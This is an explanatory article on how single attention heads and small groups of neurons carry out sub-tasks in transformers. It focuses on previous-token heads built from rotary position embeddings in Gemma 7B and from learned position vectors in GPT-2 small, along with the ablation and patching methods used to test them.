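# Meso-circuits: how single attention heads and small groups of neurons carry out sub-tasks in language models

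## Attention heads, neurons and mechanisms of intermediate size

A meso-circuit is a small mechanism inside a language model that carries out one sub-task. It is usually a single attention head or a few neurons that serve one function, so it is larger than one neuron and smaller than the multi-layer structures that produce a whole behaviour. The standard example is the previous-token head, which attends to the token before the current one and copies information from it. A model that has just processed "York" needs a mechanism like this to use the fact that the previous word was "New".

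The search for such mechanisms is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A language model develops its internal procedures during training, which adjusts billions of numerical weights until the model predicts text well. Because no one writes these procedures, researchers have to reconstruct them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this task to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Much of the field's vocabulary for attention heads comes from that paper, written by a team at the AI company Anthropic.

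Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that dates from 2017. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it computes a score, or logit, for every token that might come next, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. The network has a stack of layers between input and output, often several dozen. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions, and a feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), whose neurons transform the information at each position separately.

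### The residual stream

At every token position the model maintains one running vector, the residual stream. The vector starts out as the token's embedding, a trained list of numbers for that token, to which older models add a second trained vector for the position. Each layer reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. Leaving aside constant terms, the vector at the end is therefore a plain sum:

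final vector = embedding + outputs of all heads + outputs of all MLP neurons

The stream does no processing, and Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel through which all the layers exchange information. Because each component adds its output to the stream, an analyst can study one head or neuron at a time. Multiplying a component's output by the unembedding matrix (W_U), which converts stream vectors into logits, shows how far that component directly raised or lowered each candidate token's logit. Layer normalisation complicates this calculation because it rescales the stream before each layer reads it. Interpretability researchers often leave it out, as the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still does in its equations.

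The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A head works in a small part of that space, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to separate subspaces and never interact. What a component writes stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such cancelling in some neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, which may mean that these neurons subtract what they detect.

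Space in the residual stream is limited. By one count, the neurons in the first half of a 50-layer model outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one. Individual coordinates of the stream also have no special meaning, because one could in principle rotate the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. Directions are more useful to study, and the weights of a head or neuron show which directions it reads and writes.

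### One attention head, step by step

Write x_i for the residual stream at position i, as a column vector. The head multiplies x_i by a trained matrix W_Q to obtain a query, q_i = W_Q x_i. With a second matrix, W_K, it obtains a key from every position j, k_j = W_K x_j. The attention score for the pair is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension to keep the numbers moderate:

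s_ij = q_iᵀ k_j / √d_head

A causal mask then sets the score to minus infinity wherever j is later than i. Without it a position could read the very tokens that the model is supposed to predict. The softmax exponentiates the scores that remain and divides each by their total:

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / (sum of exp(s_ik) over all k ≤ i)

The softmax outputs are positive and sum to one across the positions that i can read from, and together they form the attention pattern. If the previous token has a score of 6 and four other positions have a score of 0, the previous token receives 99% of the attention. With a thousand other positions at 0, it receives only 29%. A head that keeps attending to the previous token throughout a long text therefore has to score it much higher than the other positions.

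The scores determine only how much the head reads from each position. A third matrix, W_V, turns each position's stream vector into a value, v_j = W_V x_j, which is the content the head reads. The head averages these values using the attention pattern as weights, r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j. A fourth matrix, W_O, maps the average back to the width of the stream, and the head adds this output, h_i = W_O r_i, to the stream at position i.

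Textbooks usually describe this step as joining the averages from all the heads in a layer into one long vector and multiplying that by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that the two descriptions are equivalent, because one can split the large matrix into one block per head, multiply each head's average by its block, and add up the results. Heads in the same layer therefore work independently of one another. Heads are usually labeled by layer and number, mostly counted from zero, so L4H11 is head 11 in layer 4.

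### Where a head attends and what it writes

Queries, keys and values are intermediate steps, and substitution removes them. Define W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K and W_OV = W_O W_V. Then

s_ij = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j / √d_head

h_i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j

A head's four matrices appear only in two products. W_QK, the QK circuit, computes a score from two stream vectors, which determines where the head attends. W_OV, the OV circuit, determines what the head writes from the vector at an attended position. Elhage and colleagues express the whole head as h(x) = (A ⊗ W_OV) · x, where A mixes information across positions and W_OV acts on the vector at each position separately. Both products pass through the head's lower-dimensional space. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this work, the stream has 768 dimensions and a head has 64, so a head can move at most a 64-dimensional portion of the vector at the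 attended token.

The paper uses a thought experiment to show that the two halves can be studied separately. The model runs once while every attention pattern is recorded, then runs again with each head forced to use its recorded pattern, whatever its scores would be. All the nonlinearity inside a head comes from its attention pattern, because each score multiplies two stream vectors together and the softmax then exponentiates the scores. Fixing the pattern removes both steps, so the head's output is a linear function of the vectors it reads. In a model with only attention layers, ignoring normalisation, everything from the input tokens to the logits becomes linear. A full transformer's MLPs remain nonlinear, but the two halves of each head can still be studied separately.

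This separation limits what a head can express. In small one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend from the present token back to an earlier one and raise the logit of a likely continuation. Suppose a single head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". The head's output depends on the attended word, "keep", and the present word can only change how strongly the head attends to it. The head therefore also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues report that such errors were common in the heads they examined.

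Attention patterns alone can mislead. When no token in the context matches a head's query, the head may attend to a default token, such as the first one in the text, whose value vector is small. A diagram of the attention weights then shows a strong link, even though the head moves little information from that token. Elhage and colleagues corrected for this in their plots by multiplying each weight by the length of the value vector at the attended position.

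A previous-token head has to respond to distance, but the formulas contain no explicit term for it. Information about position can come from the trained position vectors in the stream or, in most recent models, from rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to position. The most common question about W_OV is whether it copies, meaning that attending to a token makes the model more likely to predict that token.

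After the first layer, x_i and x_j also contain whatever earlier heads and neurons have added, so the output of one head can change the queries, keys or values of a later head. Elhage and colleagues call this composition. If a head mainly affects where a later head attends, its own attention pattern may reveal little about its purpose.

### Neurons as readers and writers

An MLP neuron works at one position at a time. It has an input weight vector w_in, a bias b, a nonlinear function f and an output weight vector w_out. Its activation is

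a = f(w_inᵀ x + b)

and it adds the vector a w_out to the stream. The dot product measures how far the stream points in the direction w_in, and f acts as a threshold. The simplest choice of f, the ReLU, returns zero for any negative number and leaves positive numbers alone; the GELU in GPT-2 is a smoothed version. Suppose that two features of the text each contribute 1 to the dot product when present, and that the bias is −1.5. Either feature alone leaves the sum at −0.5 and the neuron stays off. Both together bring it to 0.5 and the neuron switches on. It has detected a conjunction, which no purely linear map can do.

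Zhang and colleagues note that many newer models use gated MLPs such as SwiGLU. Each neuron in a gated MLP has two input vectors and one output vector. The dot product of the second input vector with the residual stream multiplies the neuron's activation.

Analysts cannot remove a neuron's threshold by freezing it, as they can with attention patterns, but the steps before and after the threshold are linear. The product of w_in with the token embeddings shows which tokens excite the neuron. Including the W_OV of an earlier head in that product shows which tokens excite the neuron when that head attends to them. On the output side, W_U w_out gives the neuron's direct effect on every logit. For a neuron in the last layer, this is the whole effect. Earlier neurons also influence the layers above them, so their total effect is harder to work out.

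Most neurons do not represent a single thing, so a list of neurons is not a list of functions. Elhage and colleagues found it much harder to form hypotheses about neurons than about heads, apart from some neurons at about 5% of the model's depth that responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. The suspected cause is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions or neurons. *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability* illustrates this with a layer of three neurons. Three features can each have their own axis, but a fourth must lie at an angle to the axes and overlap with the others. The overlap does the model little harm as long as each feature is rare, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together. But one neuron then responds to several unrelated things and one feature is spread over several neurons, so a single neuron's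 activation is ambiguous. When several neurons that share a feature are active at once, their output vectors add up along the direction they have in common, while the unrelated parts tend to cancel. A function may therefore need a group of neurons, each of which is hard to interpret alone.

It is hard to find which neurons work together, because there are so many possible groups. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, observe that n neurons allow 2ⁿ combinations. For the 3,072 neurons in one layer of GPT-2 small, that number has more than 900 digits, so researchers have to start from a clue, such as that certain neurons write in the same direction or respond to the same inputs. Researchers can also look for directions that lie across neurons instead, often with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network trained on the model's activations. These directions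 tend to be easier to interpret, but they depend on the quality of the auxiliary network, whereas heads and neurons are already part of the model and can be switched off without training anything.

### Ablation and activation patching

Attention patterns and activations are observations. A head might attend to the previous token throughout a text while the rest of the model makes no use of what it writes. To find out, researchers change the component and watch the output. Mueller and colleagues trace the popularity of the method in language models to 2020, when Vig and colleagues used it to assign causal importance scores to individual neurons and heads. The quantity of interest is a difference:

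effect = m(normal run) − m(run with the component's activation replaced)

Here m is any measure of the output, such as the logit of the correct next token. The methods differ mainly in the replacement.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. The crudest version sets the component's output to zero, which gives later layers input unlike anything they received in training, and some of the damage may come from that mismatch alone. Many studies therefore replace the output with its average over many texts, which keeps the constant part and removes only what varies with the input.

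Activation patching replaces a component's output with the output it produced on another input. Consider the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". An experimenter runs the model on the first prompt and stores one head's output at the last position. They then run the model on the second prompt, replace the head's output with the stored one, and let the remaining layers compute as usual. If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", the head carries information about which country the prompt names. Because the prompts differ only in the country, whatever the head contributes to grammar or to the general topic of capitals stays the same. The experimenter can also patch only the attention pattern or only the values, to test an account of the QK circuit separately from one of the OV circuit.

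Neither method is conclusive. If a second head does the same job, removing the first may change nothing, so a small effect is only weak evidence that a component is idle. A large effect shows that the model depends on the component for the tested inputs, but the effect can arise by several routes, since every later layer responds to the change. A large effect also doesn't show what the component computes. To find that out, the experimenter needs to test a prediction specific enough to be proved wrong, for example that patching this head will change the attention of one particular later head but not the others.

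### The term "meso-circuit"

The term "meso-circuit" comes from a May 2025 online tutorial that sorts mechanisms into three sizes. Micro-circuits are elementary operations, such as one neuron detecting one pattern. Meso-circuits combine several of these to carry out a localised sub-task. According to the tutorial, they often coincide with a whole attention head or a small, functionally cohesive group of MLP neurons, and the canonical example is the previous-token head. Macro-circuits span several layers and produce a recognisable capability. The tutorial's example is the induction circuit, in which a previous-token head works with a second head, the induction head. *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* also describes this pairing, which lets a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

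"Meso-circuit" is not a standard term. Most papers speak of heads and neurons, or use "component" for both, as *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) does. Mueller and colleagues also use "component", but admit in a footnote that it is imprecise. A search for "meso-circuit" will mostly find work in neurology, where the word has an older and unrelated meaning. The "mesocircuit hypothesis", which Schiff set out in 2010 and *Theoretical Models of Consciousness* summarises, concerns a loop between the thalamus, other deep structures and the frontal cortex. The word "circuit" is also ambiguous in work on transformers. It can mean a single linear map inside a head, as in "QK circuit", or any part of a model that accounts for some behaviour.

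Single attention heads and small groups of neurons are convenient to study because they are large enough to perform an identifiable task and small enough for a researcher to examine all their weights. The weakness of this approach is that it assumes a unit of the architecture is also a unit of function. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) lists neurons and attention heads among the parts that often fail to match functional roles.

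To explain a meso-circuit fully, researchers have to identify what it reads, which may be a token's identity, its position, or something an earlier component wrote. They also have to determine what it computes from that input, such as a match between two positions, a threshold on a sum, or a comparison, and what it writes to the residual stream and along which directions. They need to know which later components use the result, or whether it goes straight to the logits. They also have to test how those components and the model's predictions change when they remove the mechanism or feed it activations from a different text.

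## A previous-token head built from rotations: Gemma 7B

Head 8 in the first layer of Gemma 7B, an open language model from Google, attends to the token just before the current one, whatever the tokens are. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) examined how it does this in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* A first-layer head is a convenient place to start because nothing has yet been added to the residual stream, so the head reads only token embeddings. In Gemma these contain no information about position, so information about order has to come from how the head computes its attention scores.

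### Rotary position embedding

Without position information, two copies of "the" would get the same score from a later token in the first layer, however far away each copy was. RoPE, which Su and colleagues introduced in 2021, gives them different scores by rotating queries and keys before the head takes their dot product. It divides each query or key into pairs of coordinates, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates that point by an angle proportional to the token's position.

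Each pair turns at its own speed, or frequency. Heads in Gemma 7B have 256 dimensions and so 128 pairs, with frequencies

g_k = 10,000^(−2(k−1)/256), for k = 1 to 128

The fastest pair turns by 1 radian (57 degrees) per token and completes a full turn roughly every six tokens. The slowest turns by about a ten-thousandth of a radian per token and would need nearly 60,000 tokens for a full turn.

Write R for the rotation by one step, applied to all pairs at once. The query at position i becomes R^i q_i and the key at position j becomes R^j k_j. Turning two vectors by the same angle does not change their dot product, so only the difference between the positions matters:

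s_ij = (R^i q_i)ᵀ (R^j k_j) / √d_head = q_iᵀ R^(j−i) k_j / √d_head

RoPE replaces the QK circuit's single matrix W_Qᵀ W_K with W_Qᵀ R^(j−i) W_K, which is a different matrix for each offset. *AdaRoPE* (2026) points out that setting every frequency to zero turns R into the identity and leaves a head with no position encoding (NoPE). Setting only some frequencies to zero gives partial RoPE.

### Selecting offset 1

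Consider a single pair of coordinates with frequency g. Suppose that every token has the same key k, and that every token also has the same query, equal to the key turned back by one step: q = R^(−1) k. At position i, RoPE turns the query forward by i steps, which leaves it i − 1 steps ahead of the original key. RoPE also turns the key at position i − 1 forward by i − 1 steps. The two vectors now point in exactly the same direction, and the keys at other positions point elsewhere. With Δ = i − j for the offset, the score is

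s(Δ) = S cos(g(Δ − 1)), where S = |q| |k| / √d_head

S is the strength of the match, and the cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at offset 1. The score doesn't depend on the words because every token has the same query and key. Turning the query back by five steps instead of one would make a head that attends five tokens back.

Unless the model adds a bias to its keys, W_K can give every token the same key only by extracting a component that all token vectors share and discarding whatever distinguishes one token from another.

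The table gives the scores and the resulting attention for offsets 0 to 7 when g is 1 radian and S is 6. The last two columns show the case where the same strength is split equally between two pairs with frequencies 1 and 0.5, which gives s(Δ) = 3 cos(Δ − 1) + 3 cos(0.5(Δ − 1)).

| Offset | Score, one frequency | Attention, offsets 0–5 visible | Attention, offsets 0–7 visible | Score, two frequencies | Attention, offsets 0–7 visible |
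|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.24 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 4.25 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 6.00 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 6.00 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 3.24 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 4.25 | 0.13 |
| 3 | −2.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| 4 | −5.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −2.76 | 0.00 |
| 5 | −3.92 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −3.21 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 1.70 | – | 0.01 | −1.55 | 0.00 |
| 7 | 5.76 | – | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.00 |

With six positions visible, the previous token receives 0.89 of the attention. With eight, it receives only 0.52, because the key at offset 7 is 6 radians from the key at offset 1, almost a full turn (6.28 radians), and so nearly matches the query again. Adding the slower frequency largely removes this false match, since by offset 7 the slower pair has made only about half a turn and points the opposite way. The previous token's share rises to 0.74, but offsets 0 and 2 now receive 0.13 each because the slower pair barely separates neighbouring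 tokens.

Doubling the strength S to 12 raises the two-frequency head from 0.74 to 0.94, but the one-frequency head only from 0.52 to 0.61, because the score at offset 7 doubles as well. Larger norms therefore help most once a combination of frequencies has made offset 1 stand out.

One slow frequency would avoid the wrap-around but would need an enormous norm. To fit 8,000 tokens into one turn, the pair could rotate by no more than about 0.0008 radians per token. The scores at offsets 1 and 2 would then differ by about three ten-millionths of S, so a gap of 5 between them would require a strength of around 16 million. Gemma's closely spaced fast frequencies are a better solution. Between offsets 1 and 45, the fastest pair rotates by 44 radians, almost exactly seven full turns, so that pair alone gives the two offsets nearly the same score. The second-fastest pair rotates by 0.93 radians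 per token and makes about six and a half turns over the same distance, so it points in opposite directions at the two offsets.

The same method works in models without RoPE if their position vectors have the right form. Elhage and colleagues noted this in 2021 for sinusoidal position embeddings, which represent position i by sines and cosines of angles proportional to i. For one frequency, the position vector is p_i = (cos gi, sin gi), and moving one token along the text rotates it by g. If W_QK contains a rotation by one step in those two dimensions, then p_iᵀ W_QK p_j = cos(g(i − j − 1)), which is the same function of offset as before. Here the rotation is in the trained weights instead of the architecture. Elhage and colleagues used this to explain how their one-layer models could contain a few mainly positional heads, including one that attended to either the current token or the previous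 one.

### How Gemma 7B uses its frequencies

RoPE allows a head to favour nearby tokens but does not force it to. Su and colleagues had justified RoPE partly by arguing that it makes attention scores decay with distance. If that were its main effect, a previous-token head might simply be one with a strong preference for nearby tokens. Barbero and colleagues showed that the decay depends on special conditions. It appears when queries and keys are identical vectors with all entries equal, but when the entries are independent Gaussian random numbers, the expected score is zero at every distance. Barbero and colleagues also proved that for any non-zero query and any chosen offset, some key gives the highest score at exactly that offset.

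To find out which frequencies Gemma uses, they measured the lengths of the two-dimensional pieces of its queries and keys. Pair k can contribute at most the product of its two lengths, |q^(k)| |k^(k)|, to a dot product, so a pair with very short pieces has little influence on attention. They averaged these lengths over ten Shakespeare quotations and, within each layer, over all 16 heads. The slowest frequencies had by far the largest lengths in every layer. Gemma made noticeable use of the fastest frequencies mainly in the first and last layers. Value vectors, which RoPE does not rotate, showed no such pattern. Queries from Italian, Chinese, Python code and arithmetic showed almost the same pattern as those from Shakespeare.

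A preference for slow frequencies makes sense for heads that match words by meaning, because a slow rotation hardly changes the score between two tokens as the distance between them grows. Fast frequencies would disturb such a match, but they are useful to a head that selects tokens by distance alone.

Two of the 16 heads in the first layer, heads 5 and 8, used the fastest frequencies unusually heavily, especially in their keys. Their attention patterns are almost purely positional. Head 5 attends to the current token, which Barbero and colleagues call a diagonal pattern, and head 8 attends to the previous token. Barbero and colleagues found another diagonal head in the last layer. Its purpose is unclear, since a head that attends only to its own position moves no information between tokens, and they suggested that it might be an accident of training.

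Norms only set an upper limit on influence, because two long vectors contribute nothing if they are perpendicular. Barbero and colleagues therefore compared the actual scores with the largest that the query and key norms allow. For seven tokens of an example text, head 8 gave the previous token scores between 13.7 and 35.3, or about 18% to 45% of the upper limit. The diagonal head in the same layer mostly reached 70% to 80%. They say head 8's larger gap from the limit is expected, because it has to learn a rotation as well as an alignment. They describe Gemma's construction as very similar to the ideal one.

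The previous-token head matches the ideal construction more loosely than that description suggests, but its scores are still far from chance, since two random vectors in 256 dimensions would typically reach about 6% of the limit. The attention pattern can also be sharp without perfect alignment. In head 8, the current token scored between −1.5 and 5.2, and the previous token always scored at least 10.6 higher than the current one. After the softmax, even a gap of 10.6 gives the previous token about 40,000 times as much weight.

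A third head in Gemma 7B attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, as when it processes the "m" in "I'm", and otherwise to the special token that marks the beginning of the text. Fast frequencies restrict the match to the previous position. A slow pair, which turns by about 0.0002 radians per token, lowers the score of every ordinary token and raises the score of the beginning-of-text token. The scores are about 7 for an apostrophe in the previous position, about 2 for the beginning-of-text token, and zero or less for everything else.

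Barbero and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, whose slowest frequency is near 1/500,000 of a radian per token. Its queries and keys also had their largest norms at slow frequencies, and one head in the last layer relied much more on the fast ones. That head was diagonal, so the result supports the link between fast frequencies and positional attention in a second model but is not a second example of a previous-token head.

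### What the two proofs assume

The paper includes two theorems showing that previous-token heads are possible with RoPE but impossible without position encoding. Both concern a head that, for any ε > 0, places more than 1 − ε of its attention on the previous token at every position from the second up to a fixed maximum length N.

The possibility proof uses the construction from the worked example, in which every query is the same non-zero vector and every key is that vector rotated by one step. The previous token then has a score of S, and every other position has a score of S cos(g(Δ − 1)). For the proof to work, the cosine must be below 1 at every other offset. This holds when g is a non-zero rational number, because 2π is irrational and so a whole number of steps can never equal a whole number of turns. It also holds when g is an algebraic number, as RoPE's frequencies are. Every other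 score is then lower than S by some fixed fraction of S. As the query and key norms grow, these gaps grow without limit, and the previous token's share of the attention approaches 1.

The proof shows that suitable queries and keys exist, but not that training will find them, despite the theorem's wording that a head "can learn" the pattern. The proof also needs the length limit N, because longer texts contain offsets that come closer to a full turn, as offset 45 does for g = 1. One choice of norms therefore cannot guarantee the same sharpness at every length. Using more frequencies makes near-matches rarer, but the proof needs only one frequency.

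The impossibility proof uses a text of three tokens: a beginning-of-text token followed by the same word twice. Without position encoding, the two copies of the word have identical vectors and therefore identical keys. From the third position, the head must give both copies the same score, a. If b is the score of the beginning-of-text token, each copy receives

exp(a) / (exp(b) + 2 exp(a)) = 1 / (exp(b − a) + 2) < 1/2

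The head cannot give the second position more than half its attention, so it cannot be a sharp previous-token head on this text. Larger norms don't help, because the two scores remain equal.

This argument assumes that the head works in isolation, with input vectors that depend only on the words. Position vectors added to the embeddings would make the two copies different, and so could earlier layers, which can derive token order from the causal mask. Barbero and colleagues state this limit and make no claim about sequences of heads. Their result does apply to a first-layer head like Gemma's head 8, which could not produce its pattern if RoPE did not rotate its queries and keys.

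### Removing the rotation

Barbero and colleagues observed Gemma's heads but did not ablate head 8, so their work does not show whether the rest of the model depends on it. They also trained smaller, two-billion-parameter Gemma models from scratch with parts of RoPE missing. On Wikipedia text, removing the slowest quarter of the frequencies slightly improved perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 4.463 to 4.441. Removing RoPE altogether worsened it to 4.859. Removing the fastest quarter gave 4.459, no worse than full RoPE, even though the fastest remaining rotation would be only about 0.1 radians per token. On a second dataset, of instructions and answers, removing the fastest quarter made predictions slightly worse. Positional heads in trained models usually seem to use the fastest frequencies, but a model trained without them can predict text about as well.

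Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, tested the rotation more directly in trained models. The ideal score for one frequency splits into two parts:

cos(g(Δ − 1)) = cos g cos gΔ + sin g sin gΔ

The cosine part has the same value at offsets 1 and −1, so only the sine part can distinguish the token before from the token after. In the ideal head with g = 1, removing the sine part moves the peak from offset 1 to offset 0, and the head attends mainly to the current token.

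Li removed the sine part from one head at a time in three RoPE models: Pythia-410m, Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3-8B. The test text was a random sequence of tokens followed by the same sequence again. Predicting the second copy depends on the induction circuit, so the loss on this text indicates whether the circuit's previous-token head still works. In Pythia-410m, the removal had the largest effect in L5H2, which has the strongest previous-token attention of the model's 384 heads, and raised the loss from 0.52 to 2.24. In Pythia-1.4B, the largest effect was in L1H11, also the strongest previous-token head, where the loss rose from 0.56 to 1.11. In Llama-3-8B, it was in L14H26, the second strongest of 1,024, where the loss rose from 0.30 to 0.91.

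These interventions are good evidence for the mechanism because Li removed only the directional part of a head's score. The head with the largest effect was also one that could be identified in advance from the account. For between 92% and 99% of heads, the intervention changed the loss by less than 0.01. But it also had almost no effect for several other heads with strong previous-token attention. Li suggests that these heads are redundant, but ablating one head at a time cannot confirm this.

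These models learned to use the rotation, but previous-token heads can also form without it. Li also trained small two-layer models with RoPE while penalising the sine part until it vanished, and previous-token heads still formed, after about 1.4 times as many training steps. A sum of cosines is symmetric, so a peak at offset 1 comes with another at offset −1, but the causal mask hides the second peak. An ablation that badly damages a trained model therefore doesn't show that the model needed the ablated part to learn the task.

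### Positional heads in newer models

A stricter definition of a positional head lets researchers search whole models for such heads. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, call a head positional on a given text if its attention scores stay at the same positions when the earlier tokens' vectors are swapped around, and symbolic if the scores move with the vectors. They prove that a head can be both only if it gives all the earlier positions the same score. To measure this behaviour, they gave models a long list of people and their favourite colours, swapped blocks of the text and compared the average attention to each block before and after the swap.

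They applied this measure to models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2 and Llama 3 families. In Gemma 2 2B, which they describe in most detail, early heads tended to be positional and late heads symbolic. Across the families, symbolic behaviour was associated with slow frequencies and positional behaviour with moderately fast ones. At the fastest frequencies, some heads spread their attention almost evenly.

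This last result seems to conflict with Gemma 7B, where the positional heads used the fastest frequencies most. The difference may come partly from the measurement. Urrutia and colleagues examined each frequency separately, and a frequency of 1 radian by itself cannot pick out one position in a long text. They also averaged attention over blocks of tokens, which would blur a pattern that repeats every six tokens. A previous-token head adds up many fast frequencies and has to distinguish neighbouring tokens, so this test is poorly suited to finding it.

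The same work shows that if a head uses one frequency to find a given position among n, a rotation of more than 2π/n per token gives its attention more than one peak. At 1 radian per token, the limit falls between six and seven positions, which agrees with the drop from 0.89 to 0.52 in the worked example. Barbero and colleagues prove that such a frequency never produces exact ties, but at any realistic norm a near-tie is enough to ruin the pattern.

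*Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues, 2026) examines how such heads develop in training. The researchers trained a 12-layer RoPE model with one head per layer on a task in which each number tells the model how many tokens to jump back. In one layer, the keys pointed in nearly the same direction, and the angle of each query encoded how far back to attend. This is the previous-token construction with an offset that varies with the current token. On inputs longer than those in training, the model did worse on this task than on a similar one that required matching letters. The paper derives this difference from the geometry of the two mechanisms and reports that it also appears in larger pretrained models.

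Some newer designs apply RoPE to only some dimensions or some layers. The Pythia models apply it to a quarter of each head's dimensions, which is enough for L5H2 to be a strong previous-token head. In 2025, Yang and colleagues proposed RNoPE, which alternates layers with and without RoPE. According to Urrutia and colleagues' 2025 account, this improved performance, particularly in question answering, but the improvement does not show which layers form previous-token heads. The impossibility theorem would rule out a sharp previous-token head in such a model only where the input contains no information about order, as in a first layer without RoPE. A later layer without RoPE could still contain one if earlier layers had written positions into the residual stream.

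Other designs extend the rotation to the OV circuit. Standard RoPE affects only where a head attends. In *RoVE*, García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers (2026) point out that a token's value is the same whatever its distance from the query. If a head divides its attention between offsets 1 and 2, its output therefore doesn't show which content came from which position. RoVE also rotates the values by position, then turns the head's output back by the query's position, so that each token's content ends up rotated by its offset from the query. In a 354-million-parameter model, this lowered perplexity slightly at the training length of 1,024 tokens, from 15.64 to 15.52, and from 293 to 134 at twice that length. García-Castellanos and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V4, a large language model from 2026, uses the same operation for a different reason. Because its keys and values share storage, the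 rotation of the keys would otherwise carry over into the values. In models that rotate values this way, a previous-token head's output depends on the offset as well as the token.

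## Previous-token heads with learned positions: GPT-2 small

Instead of rotating its queries and keys, GPT-2 small stores a trained vector for each of the 1,024 positions in its context and adds it to the token's embedding at the input. A previous-token head could use these vectors as a lookup table, so that the query at position 57 matches the vector for position 56. L4H11 attends to the previous token very consistently, but it does not seem to rely on such a simple lookup. In informal experiments that Adam Yedidia published in August 2023, the head kept its pattern even when ten neighbouring positions shared one position vector.

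### Measuring previous-token attention

To find previous-token heads, researchers run a model on many inputs and average each head's attention at each offset. The average at offset 1 is the head's previous-token score:

score = average of A_(i, i−1) over all positions i and all inputs

In GPT-2 small, 69 of the 144 heads meet Yedidia's loosest criterion, which is that offset 1 has a higher average than any other offset. To rank them, he divided the second-highest average by the average at offset 1. The ratio was 0.01 for L4H11, 0.18 for L5H6, 0.33 for both L2H2 and L3H3, and between 0.43 and 0.52 for the next seven heads.

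Yedidia took the ratio of 0.01 to mean that L4H11 gives the previous token a hundred times as much attention as everything else combined, but the ratio compares offset 1 with only one other offset. It also largely misses attention to the first token of the text. That token is at a different offset from each position, so attention to it hardly raises the average for any one offset. This attention can be large. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* that in most layers of GPT-2 small, tokens in the second half of a text give the first position 56% of their attention on average.

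In ordinary text, a head that links "Jackson" to "Michael" will often attend to the previous token because of the words rather than their order. Testing the head on random tokens removes such associations.

There is no agreed threshold for calling a head a previous-token head, so a count of such heads means little without the criterion. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, use the label "prev-token" for heads that give the previous token more than 0.15 of their attention. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) uses a selectivity score instead. At a threshold of 50, it counts 13 previous-token heads in Pythia 1B, 11 in OLMo 1B and 12 in OLMoE 1B-7B. At 100, the counts fall to 8, 9 and 8.

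### The helix of position vectors

GPT-2 small's position vectors have 768 dimensions, but three dimensions account for about 90% of their variance. The vectors for successive positions form a helix when plotted in those three dimensions, as Yedidia reported in *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* (2023). He found a clear helix in eight of nine GPT-2 models, all except the largest, GPT-2 XL.

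On a regular helix, the same rotation and shift take any position to the one before it. A head could therefore use one fixed set of weights to find the previous position anywhere in the text, much as it could use a rotation with sinusoidal embeddings. *gpt2 positional encs* reports that the position vectors lie in a subspace roughly orthogonal to the token embeddings, so a head can read position with little interference from the words.

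The vector for the last position does not fit the helix. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, suspect it is undertrained, because the model was never trained to predict a token after the 1,024th.

### Blurring the positions

Yedidia first replaced the position vectors in each group of five, ten or twenty neighbouring positions with their average. GPT-2 small's output hardly changed, which suggests that it doesn't need the exact vectors to track word order within a group. When prompted to repeat "apple orange", the model still assigned more than 99% probability to "apple" or a variant of it as the first word. When he reversed the two words, it assigned an equally high probability to "orange". Performance began to break down only with groups of about 50 or 100 positions.

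The attention patterns of L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11 also stayed nearly the same. When Yedidia later plotted all 144 heads, most showed little difference, but the averaging mattered for two first-layer heads, L0H4 and L0H7. He said he had not examined these plots carefully.

The model must therefore have another source of information about order. Yedidia proposed that this source is the causal mask. If heads in the early layers attend broadly to the preceding tokens, their outputs will differ from one position to the next, and later heads can use the difference.

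To test this, he left the position vectors intact but set attention to the previous position to zero at every fifth position in layers 0 to 3. L4H11's pattern broke down at the affected positions. The head therefore depends on something that earlier heads move from the previous token to the current one.

Broad attention could repair the blurred positions. Suppose one coordinate of the position vectors rises by 1 per token. After averaging in groups of ten, it stays constant for ten tokens and then jumps by 10. A head that averages this coordinate over the last 50 tokens adds one new value at each step and drops the value from 50 tokens earlier, which is always 50 lower. Its output therefore rises by 50/50 = 1 per token, as the original coordinate did. With groups of 100, the output would stay constant for 50 tokens at a time.

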